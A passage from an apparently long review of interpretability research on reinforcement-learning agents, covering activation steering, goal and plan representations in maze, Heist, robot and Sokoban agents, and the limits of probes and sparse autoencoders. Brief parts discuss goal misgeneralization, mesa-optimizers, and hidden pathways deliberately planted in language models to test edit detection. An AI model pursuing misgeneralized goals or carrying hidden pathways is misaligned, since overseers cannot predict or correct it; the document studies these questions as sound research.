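Poupart and colleagues' own method, Policy Gradient Steering, starts from the actions. Let $h$ be the activations we intend to change, $G_t$ the reward that followed the action at time $t$ under a temporary rule such as "+1 for the upper route", and $b$ the average reward to expect from that situation. When the runs come from the policy itself, the steering vector is

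$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-b)\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the change in the activations that would most increase the probability of the action $a_t$, given the observation $o_t$. The formula averages these changes, with positive weight for actions that turned out better than expected and negative weight for those that turned out worse. At the fork, going up and going down have different gradients even though the activations are the same. One example run per route was enough to get nearly the same result, 82% for the upper route and 83% for the lower.

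The method closes 91% of the gap between the unmodified policy and the retrained network for the upper route, and 74% for the lower. It closes 68% and 60% of the gap between the unmodified policy and a perfect 100%. It works in both directions, which neither of the maze vectors does. The agent's paths became only slightly longer, from an average of 4.36 steps to 4.54 when Poupart and colleagues requested the upper route.

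Combining these vectors can also increase their effect. Poupart and colleagues fitted one vector for each of three chess tactics (forks, pins and skewers) in a network that imitates human players. Alone, each vector raised the log probability of the correct move in puzzles involving its tactic by 0.40 nats on average. With all three active, the average gain was 0.80 nats.

Strong steering of this kind is weaker evidence about goals than it might seem. The more a method optimises its edit for an effect on behaviour, the less its success reveals about the network's existing goals. The cheese-tracking channels were interesting because the team found them by observing how the network responds to cheese, before trying to control anything with them. Policy Gradient Steering starts from the desired behaviour and calculates a change to the activations that produces it. Its success shows that some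 change makes the agent go up at the fork, but not that the network already represented a preference between the routes.

### Steering robots to a supplied target

*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, November 2026) applied a similar idea to robot arms. The policies receive camera images and an instruction, then refine random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements. Such policies often reach for the wrong object, especially when the scene resembles a training scene where a different object was the right one. This looks much like the maze agent walking to where the cheese used to be.

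Gökmen and colleagues first learn 64 fixed offsets to the policy's activations from existing demonstrations. Training favours offsets whose effects on the policy's predicted movements are consistent across scenes and different from one another. The researchers then measure where each offset moves the gripper. To steer the arm, a person clicks on an object, or a vision-language model points to the one named in the instruction. The method adjusts the strengths of the offsets until the predicted movement ends near that target, and adds the scaled offsets to the activations at every refinement step.

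On a real robot arm, success rose from 32% to 79%, counting each partial success as half. The table gives simulation results for the policy $\pi_{0.5}$; in these tests, the simulator supplied the target's exact position.

| Simulated test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| 62 tasks that the policy usually fails | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| Familiar tasks, objects in new positions | 26.6% | 45.6% |
| Familiar scenes, new goals | 26.0% | 52.1% |
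| Familiar tasks, changed appearance | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| Familiar tasks, reworded instructions | 96.4% | 84.1% |

Random offsets of the same size left success on the 62 hard tasks at 4.9%, so the improvement from steering depends on the learned offsets. But the unsteered policy isn't a fair baseline, because it has to work out where the target is, while the steered policy is given the location. Gökmen and colleagues also tried a crude controller that moves the gripper straight towards the target and hands control back to the policy within 8 cm. It succeeded on 16.7% of the hard tasks, achieving about three quarters of steering's improvement. But on the four kinds of familiar task it averaged 36.6%, compared with 58.9% for the unsteered policy and 63.8% for the steered one. Steering preserves what the policy has learned about approaching objects and avoiding obstacles, which a straight-line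 movement doesn't use.

In these experiments, the target comes from a person, another model or the simulator, and the offsets only push the gripper towards it. High steering success therefore shows that the policy can carry out a target chosen for it, but not that it represents a target of its own or that the offsets change such a representation.

The last two rows of the table show that steering can lower the success of a policy that already does well, an effect the maze experiments didn't measure. Changing an object's appearance or rewording an instruction leaves the right movement the same, so the policy usually succeeds without help. Steering it towards the correct target lowered its success by more than 12 percentage points in both cases. Mini and colleagues tested retargeting by how well it brought the agent to a new place. A fuller test would also mark the square that the agent was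 already heading for and check that it still gets there.

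## An agent with four possible targets

The agent with the cheese-tracking channels had only one object to find. A master's project at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, looked for goal representations in an agent that had to find several objects in turn. This agent plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which a gem lies in a maze behind up to three locks. To open them, the agent must collect a blue key, then a green key, then a red key, so its current target is always one of four objects.

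### The network and the cross maze

The network has five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze agent. Its design comes from Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues' *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which cut layers from a standard network to make it easier to interpret. The first layer (1a) has 16 channels, and the other four (2a, 2b, 3a and 4a) have 32 each. Three fully connected layers follow. In Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, this design concentrated the object detectors in one layer.

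The Cape Town researchers trained their agent for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of mazes, because the small network did not learn the game from the usual few hundred mazes. The trained agent earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

In ordinary Heist mazes, the locks determine the order in which the agent collects objects, so its route is weak evidence of what it prefers. The researchers therefore built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. This looks like goal misgeneralization, since the agent competently follows an order that was necessary in training but isn't in the new maze.

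The rule "blue first" already predicts 93% of these choices, so the unedited runs provide little evidence about how the network represents its target. Most of the evidence comes from editing the activations.

### The same channels for every target

The researchers looked for channels dedicated to one target by recording a run through a T-shaped maze. At each step, they put each of the four objects in turn in the same place and averaged each channel's activations over the whole grid. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels respond to all four objects, at a different average level for each, and the researchers found none that respond to only one object.

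As the agent moves, the four levels rise and fall together. Their correlation averages 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared mechanism. But the four versions of each picture have the same walls and agent position, so even a channel that didn't respond to the object would show a correlation of 1. The gaps between the levels are better evidence than the correlations.

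In layer 1a, by contrast, five channels each identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy, another five do so for the red key, and three do so for the gem. So the network has specialised detectors, but it merges their signals almost immediately.

The levels also change during an episode. In layer 4a, the average activation of channel 18 starts at −12.6 and climbs to −0.8 as the agent collects the objects. The activation is strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and it jumps to nearly zero around an object when the agent picks it up. The researchers call this spatial gating.

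### Adding one number to a whole layer

If activation level marks the current target, shifting the level should change the target. The researchers added the same constant to every activation in a layer and tried a range of values. The table shows the strongest effects they report.

| Layer | Constant added | Object | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Blue key | 93% |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
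| 4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| 1a | Best value tried | Gem | 50% |

Without an edit, the agent takes the green key, the red key or the gem first in at most 7% of runs, so the floor for each lies between 0 and 7%. Steering to the green key closes about 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Steering to the red key closes about half of it in layer 4a and about three quarters in layer 2a. These are the best results from a sweep over many constants, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. Choosing the constant on one set of mazes and testing it on another would be fairer, especially since the researchers say it is hard to predict which value will produce which target.

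If the activation level marks the target, the targets should change in a set order as the level rises, and I think the results half confirm this. Activations become less negative as the agent collects objects, so adding a positive constant should imitate a later stage of the game and move the target from the blue key to the green key, then to the red key and the gem. The green key at +4.8 fits, and so do the results in layer 2a, where the gem needs a larger constant than the red key. The red key at −5.8 doesn't fit, because more negative activations should imitate the start of the game, when the blue key is the target. The researchers suggest that the signal may somehow wrap around, but they aren't sure.

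Other small agents may be harder to redirect. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tried to locate and retarget goal-directed reasoning in an agent in an open-ended environment, but found only reflexes tied to particular goals. Edits could partly retarget these reflexes.

### Setting regions to zero

The researchers tested spatial gating by setting activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze. The walls were unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the object in the fourth arm in 100% of tests. When they shuffled the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever objects they held.

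They then removed channels from the edit to find the smallest set that still kept the agent out of a region. Thirteen of the 32 channels were enough to do this every time. Dropping a single channel from those thirteen lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

The researchers describe negative activations as suppressing the representation of future targets. If so, we might expect removing them to attract the agent to those targets, but it has the opposite effect. It seems simpler to say that negative activations mark a region as worth visiting and zero activations mark it as finished.

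They also regard these tests as their stronger causal evidence that activation level encodes the target. The tests show that the network uses these activations to choose where to go. But the edit works regardless of which object is in the arm, so it provides little evidence about how the network distinguishes a green key from a red one. The evidence for that part of the claim comes mainly from the added constants and the differences in average activation level.

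Zeroing may also erase more than the target. If the thirteen channels also carry information about the corridor, the agent may avoid the arm because it no longer detects a passage there. Replacing the arm's activations with those from the same maze without the key would remove only the information about the key and keep the information about the corridor.

### Reading the target and the direction

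The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to read the current target and the direction to move. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time for each, if its four possible answers are equally common.

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First dense layer | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second dense layer | 76.8% | 67.3% |
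| Third dense layer | 20.4% | 21.1% |

They infer that the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers turn it into a movement. The target column supports this fairly well. The direction column supports it less clearly, because accuracy falls between layers 3a and 4a, and its peak in the second dense layer is only 3.7 points above its value in 3a.

Two of the low scores probably reflect the probes more than the network. The probe on the whole of layer 1a scored 20%, but the information is there, since some of the layer's channels identify single objects with over 90% accuracy. The low score for the third dense layer is even odder, because in Hilton and colleagues' design its outputs include the scores for each action, so the agent's next move should be easy to read there. Either the probe fitted badly or "direction" means something other than the next move.

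Even a probe score of 99.3% doesn't establish that the network uses the target information the probe recovers. The order of the keys is fixed, so the objects still in the picture determine the current target. A probe could therefore recover the target from a layer that only recorded which objects remain.

### Edits far outside the normal range

In a further experiment, the researchers set one position in one channel to a chosen value, much as Mini and colleagues did to retarget the maze agent. Different values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects, which again suggests that the activation level matters. But most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The researchers warn that these edits, like the added constants, may exploit structure in the weights that the agent never uses in ordinary play.

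Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen in a network small enough to check by hand. Three units each output zero unless their input is positive, and the network answers "A" if the outputs add up to more than zero. To change the answer for a B input to "A", the edit adds the average difference in activations between A inputs and B inputs to that input's activations.

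| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while the second works through unit 1, which real A inputs also use. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the first edit had found the network's way of recognising A. Grant and colleagues stress that how harmful this is depends on what is being claimed. Which units an edit works through matters a great deal if we want to know how the agent picks its target when nobody interferes, but not if we only want to send it to the green key.

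Zero lies within the normal range here, unlike in some late channels of the maze agent, so the region edits are better evidence than the extreme values. But values that are each normal can still form an abnormal combination. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, normal activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. When thirteen channels are at zero in an arm and the other nineteen still signal a key there, the later layers may receive a combination that never occurs in play.

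In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could tell exactly which edits depended on them. Two common measures of how far edited activations lie from normal ones identified these edits poorly, and on one of the two tasks they did worse than chance in every model. Some of the planted pathways kept every later neuron within its own normal range and were especially hard to detect. So an edit that keeps neurons within their normal ranges may still not work through the model's usual pathways.

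In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on pushing later neurons out of range. This low figure is only partly reassuring, because Liu and Chen's test detected most of the obvious planted pathways but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. The figure also comes from language models, and from edits much milder than most of the single-position edits in Heist.

### Full reconstruction without an explanation

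A channel that responds to all four objects might be a mixture of several simpler features. The usual tool for separating such mixtures is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big],\qquad \hat x=Dz+b$$

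where $z$ contains the feature activations, the columns of $D$ are the patterns they add to the layer, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features.

The Cape Town researchers trained five autoencoders on each of layers 3a and 4a, each with four times as many features as its layer had channels. The autoencoders preserved 102% of the agent's task performance in layer 3a and 99.6% in layer 4a, and explained nearly all the variance in the activations. But like the channels, each feature responded to several objects at different levels and could send the agent to several different objects when edited.

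Taken as completeness scores, 99.6% and 102% would mean that there was nothing left to explain. But they measure how well the autoencoder copies the layer, and a perfect copy would score 100% while explaining nothing. (The extra 2% is presumably noise or a lucky side effect of the reconstruction.) Explained variance has the same limitation:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

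This score is normalised so that always predicting the average activation gives the lowest value and perfect reconstruction gives the highest, and neither reference point is related to goals.

The autoencoder could easily have copied its input. Each position in these layers has 32 activations, and the autoencoder has 128 features to rebuild them. Any number $x$ equals $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, so two features per channel, 64 in all, can reproduce the layer exactly. The sparsity penalty discourages this, but if it were too weak, we would see nearly perfect reconstruction.

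That makes the negative result ambiguous. The researchers conclude that the shared channels are a real property of the network, since the autoencoders could have separated the objects and didn't. But an autoencoder that had nearly copied the channels would also fail to separate the objects. The number of features active at each position would help to distinguish the two explanations.

An autoencoder's failure to find a separate feature for the green key is weak evidence that the network has none. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On real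 language models, autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90).

### Testing features against a known strategy

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead checked features against concepts they had defined themselves. Their agent, a small transformer, plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). It sees a board of nine objects and puts them one by one into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule the agent never sees. There are two possible rules, and they assign every shape to different buckets:

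| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

A sensible agent tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects it. It should therefore average about half a mistake per nine-object board. In the example episodes, the agent follows this strategy. Under rule 1, for instance, it puts a triangle in bucket 2, the game rejects the move, and it then puts a triangle in bucket 3.

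For each concept, such as "the agent chose a circle", Tan and colleagues selected the features that, when active, coincided with the concept at least 80% of the time. Recall is the share of decisions involving the concept on which at least one selected feature was active. Precision is how often a decision involved the concept when at least one selected feature was active. Tan and colleagues used 10,000 held-out decisions.

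| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks, because a group of features that was always active would also have 100% recall. Its precision would be about 25% if the agent used the four buckets equally often. From that baseline, the bucket features close only 35% of the gap to perfect precision, while the shape features close 63%. Tan and colleagues trained their autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores as well as rebuild its activations, which directly encouraged it to form features for the chosen bucket.

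Still, this test could have revealed a failure that a reconstruction score can't. An autoencoder that reproduced the activations perfectly but had no feature selective for circles would have scored zero on that concept.

The evidence for features that represent the strategy itself is weaker. One feature is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as it should if the agent is trying out rule 2. Another feature is active when the agent successfully puts a square in bucket 2, which fits rule 1. Each description comes from the 64 decisions on which that feature was most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) class a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. They ask for predictions on unseen cases where the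 feature should and shouldn't be active.

Tan and colleagues don't report any interventions either, so we don't know whether the agent uses these features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that could test this. It changes a feature's activation from $z$ to $z'$ and adds only the difference, $D(z'-z)$, to the original activations, which keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the result. If switching off the circle feature on the first move made the agent start with a move that fits rule 1, that would be good evidence that the feature helps determine which rule the agent tries first.

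## Plan representations in Sokoban agents

Researchers have studied agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, by reading features from the agents' activations and editing them to see whether the agents' moves change. The features they found mostly represent the route ahead rather than the goal of that route.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 board with walls. The agent gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

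*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that later studies examined. The usual version has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid that matches the board square by square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Unlike the maze agent, it has memory, because each layer carries its activations over to the next tick and the next move.

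Guez and colleagues argued that the network learns to plan, even though its design contains no planning algorithm. It solved 99% of the easier test levels, and it solved more levels when they made it wait a few steps before its first move. This evidence is purely behavioural, so it doesn't show what the network does with the extra time.

### Plans and goals

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. A goal is the purpose of those actions. Suppose an agent plans to push a box three squares right and two squares up, onto a target. The same plan would suit an agent whose goal is to get every box onto a target, to finish in as few steps as possible, or to get just this box onto a target. If we could read the plan perfectly, we could predict the next few moves without knowing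 which of these goals the agent had.

A plan can also explain moves that a goal doesn't. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their DRC agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level. The plan they decoded from its activations changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and they conclude that the agent circles to get more time to plan. If we used action agreement to score the hypothesis that the agent is trying to finish quickly, these steps would count as errors, even though they probably help it finish.

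### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen easy levels. They guessed that it stores its plan as a map with two labels for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so a probe that reads them from the current activations predicts the agent's behaviour.

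They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. For each square, a probe received only the 32 activations at that position in one layer. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the raw observation of the board.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here because the agent never pushes a box off about 90% of squares, so always answering "never" would be about 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over the five possible labels. The table shows these averages.

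| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, one position | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one position | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one position | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw observation, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The probes on the activations are clearly better. Giving them a 3×3 patch of activations helped only a little (from 0.93 to 0.95 for box pushes in layer 2), so the network seems to store most of the plan for a square at that square's position.

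The raw observation is a weak baseline, though, because a linear probe given one square, or even nine, cannot find a route across the board. A stronger baseline would be a simple route-finder that is given the whole board and matches each box to a nearby target. If it predicted the agent's pushes almost as well as the probes on the network's activations do, much of those probes' success would be due to competent players making similar moves on the same level. The network would still be computing the route, since the probes are too simple to do so themselves.

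Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. Even with a whole layer's activations as input, probes for these actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to locations on the map rather than as a list of actions.

The map improves as the network computes. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it fifteen ticks of computation, the decoded arrows more accurately predicted what it later did. This helps explain why waiting makes the agent more successful.

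### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels, the agent had to walk along one of the two routes to reach the boxes, and in another 200 it had to push a box along one of them. Without an edit, it took the short route.

The edit uses the probes' own weights. If $g_{x,y}$ contains the 32 activations at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for label $k$, the edit is

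$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

At every step, they added the vector for "never" to every square on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route at each step until the agent had set off along that route. They counted the edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives averages over five probes or five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations.

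| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The probe vectors beat the random ones in every layer, but the random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. Five success rates can average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points only if at least one of them is about 69% or higher, so at least one set of random vectors sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels.

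This is probably because most of the edit only has to disrupt the activations along the short route. That leaves only the long route, whether or not the later layers decode the disruption as "never". Consistent with this, when Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's path.

The box test in layer 3 is therefore the most convincing of the six. Random vectors rarely worked there, and the probe vectors closed 80% of the gap between the random vectors and perfect control. In layer 1, the probe vectors closed only 36% of the corresponding gap for the box's path.

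The edits can also make the agent play better. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. The agent solved none of these by default, but most of them when it had time to wait. Adding an arrow for the agent's path into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels without waiting. Disrupting the agent's existing plan isn't enough to solve these levels, because the agent also has to find a solution.

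### Good predictions from features that don't steer

In the corridor levels, adding an accurate probe's vector did not always work. The probe for box pushes is most accurate in layer 2, but adding its vector there worked no better than adding a random one. The vector for the agent's path worked very well in the same layer. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans around this layer.

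Similar mismatches between probe accuracy and steering success appeared in other networks. In a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per move, the box probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but steering worked much better in layer 6. In a network without memory, steering worked very well in the first layer, although probes were more accurate in later ones.

A 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues shows the gap most clearly. They trained probes on difficult levels, where the agent can't just push the nearest box. They then edited the activations at single steps to change the probe's output and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

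| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average steering success | Best of three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps, but editing with it changes the outcome only about one time in twenty. The probe for the next target is the closest of the four to a probe for a goal, and it is the worst at both prediction and control, so this agent's route is much easier to read and edit than its destination.

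Taufeeque and colleagues added the last column because steering the agent into a push that would ruin the level often fails. For the box probe, they tried all three of the other directions and counted a success if any one worked. This is a reasonable way to test whether the feature has any influence, but it raises the score. If each direction worked half the time independently, at least one of the three would work 87.5% of the time.

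A low score also doesn't prove that the agent ignores a feature. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the edit contradicted the old plan still present in the rest of the board. They suggest this contradiction may have caused some of the failures.

That may be part of why the two studies got such different results when steering the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues could redirect it in at least 90% of levels, while the success rate in the 2024 study averaged 7.1%. Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeated the edit, and used simple levels with a ready alternative. The 2024 study tested for a particular change at a particular step, in hard levels. The two probes also have slightly different labels, since one predicts how the agent enters a square and the other how it leaves. Steering success therefore depends on the edit and the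 levels as well as on the feature.

### The path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, went back to the 2024 network, which had trained separately from Bush and colleagues' agent. They inspected all 96 of its channels by hand and labelled most of them. Fifty-nine are path channels, which hold the planned routes:

- 20 channels for box movements, each tied to one direction
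- 10 channels for the agent's movements, also tied to one direction
- 29 channels that combine several directions

Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold only the next action, and the researchers couldn't label the remaining 21.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps about ten to fifty ahead. This lets the network represent plans in which two boxes pass through the same square in different directions, which a map with one arrow per square can't do. The network keeps the later direction in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

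To find out where the network stores its plan between moves, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the memory from one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the recent position of the boxes, but they lost anything the network had computed earlier.

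The study reports the results as percentage drops in the solve rate, which could mean percentage points or shares of the original rate. They appear to be shares, because the study describes another edit, after which the network solved no levels, as a drop of 100%. The unedited network solves only 76.6% of these medium-difficulty levels, so its solve rate couldn't have fallen by 100 percentage points. The last column of the table converts the drops on this basis.

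| Memory removed from | Reported drop | Implied solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| No channels | – | 76.6% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | 45% |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |

The third row compares 37 channels from each group because the groups differ in size. Removing memory from the path channels still does about four times as much damage as removing it from the other group, which is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the memory the agent relies on.

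The 57.6% and 10.5% figures measure the effect of removing the channels' memory between moves, not how much each group contributes to the agent's behaviour overall. Without the path channels' memory, the agent can still solve many levels, perhaps because it can work out a new plan at each move. Without their memory, the other channels can still do their work within a single move. Four of them pass the next action directly to the output, and the agent couldn't play properly without them.

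### Control next to the output

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. They tested this on 10,000 transitions and counted a success if they could get the agent to take any alternative action, much as in the best-of-three scores above, which the table includes for comparison.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
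| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The channels work better than the probes, especially for the agent's own movements. The 53.2% figure is probably an underestimate, because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps where it was pushing one.

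The highest scores come from editing the pooled channels, and they are the least informative about goals. The movement channels feed the grid next-action channels, which mark the next move at the agent's square. The pooled channels spread this signal over the whole grid, and the final stage of the network uses it to produce the action. Editing a pooled channel therefore replaces a decision the network has already made, and it would work just as well in an agent whose goal was to trap every box in a corner.

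We could control any agent completely by overwriting its actions, without knowing anything about what is inside it. So if we ranked features by how well they control the next action, the top ones would tend to be those closest to the output, regardless of how they relate to the agent's goal.

Editing the network once and watching several later moves would be more informative. An edit to the next action should affect one move, an edit to the plan should affect a stretch of the route, and an edit to the goal should affect every later plan. Bush and colleagues' test is closer to this because the agent has to complete the level by the long route, but they kept repeating part of the edit.

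In the 2024 study, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. We would expect this if the edit had changed the plan but not the goal.

### The path that connects first

If the activations contain routes, what makes the network choose one route over another? Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the answer to the weights between channels:

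1. On the first tick, the network starts short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. On later ticks, it extends these pieces a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls stop them. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. If a piece runs into a dead end, negative activation spreads back along it and weakens it, which gives other branches a chance.
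4. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

They tested several of these steps. For example, when they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. They also turned negative activations positive where a path was about to fade. This kept the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative activations also have other uses.

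This process normally favours short routes, because a shorter path needs fewer extensions to connect a box to a target. To test whether the network favours a path for being shorter or for connecting sooner, Taufeeque and colleagues planted two partly finished paths in its memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each was missing two squares. The network chose the longer path, which arrived with stronger activation. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter path.

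Each step reduced this network's training reward by 0.1, so six extra pushes would reduce it by 0.6. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore take the 7-square path in both cases. That prediction is wrong for the first choice, while the rule "take whichever path connects first, and the stronger one if they tie" predicts both choices correctly.

This was one specially prepared level, and the two goals will usually lead to the same choice in ordinary play. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report how often they lead to different ones. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which they removed a wall while their own agent was partway through, opening a shorter route for a box. The agent switched to the new route in three levels and kept to the old one in two. They suspect that it sometimes treats a finished route as needing no further search. The two levels where it kept the old route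 again conflict with always preferring the shortest route, but the three switches show that it doesn't always keep the first connected path either.

The agent's preference for short paths comes from the weights that extend the paths. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels' activations don't represent a plan's length or the step penalty. Someone who searched the activations for a feature meaning "fewer steps is better" could therefore find nothing and wrongly conclude that the agent had no such preference.

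The critic may take path length into account, even though length doesn't guide the policy's choice between paths. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, it would be a mistake to infer the policy's goal from the critic, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the wall.

Bush and colleagues infer that the network's search aims to connect boxes with targets. When they removed the agent that pushes the boxes from the board, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets. Their inference fits the other results well, but in some levels without the agent the network later dropped its plan, and they don't know why.

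A more direct test would repeat the maze retargeting experiment in Sokoban. Eight channels in Taufeeque and colleagues' network mostly mark targets, so researchers could edit them to mark an empty square as a target and see whether the agent pushes a box there. Neither team reports trying this. Taufeeque and colleagues mention in their notes that disabling one of these channels changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. This suggests that the channel matters, but not that it sets the box's destination.

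### Is this a learned optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. People worry that such systems could be prone to goal misgeneralization. Taufeeque and colleagues say the network has an internal planning process and a learned value function, and that its values differ from the reward in a harmless way.

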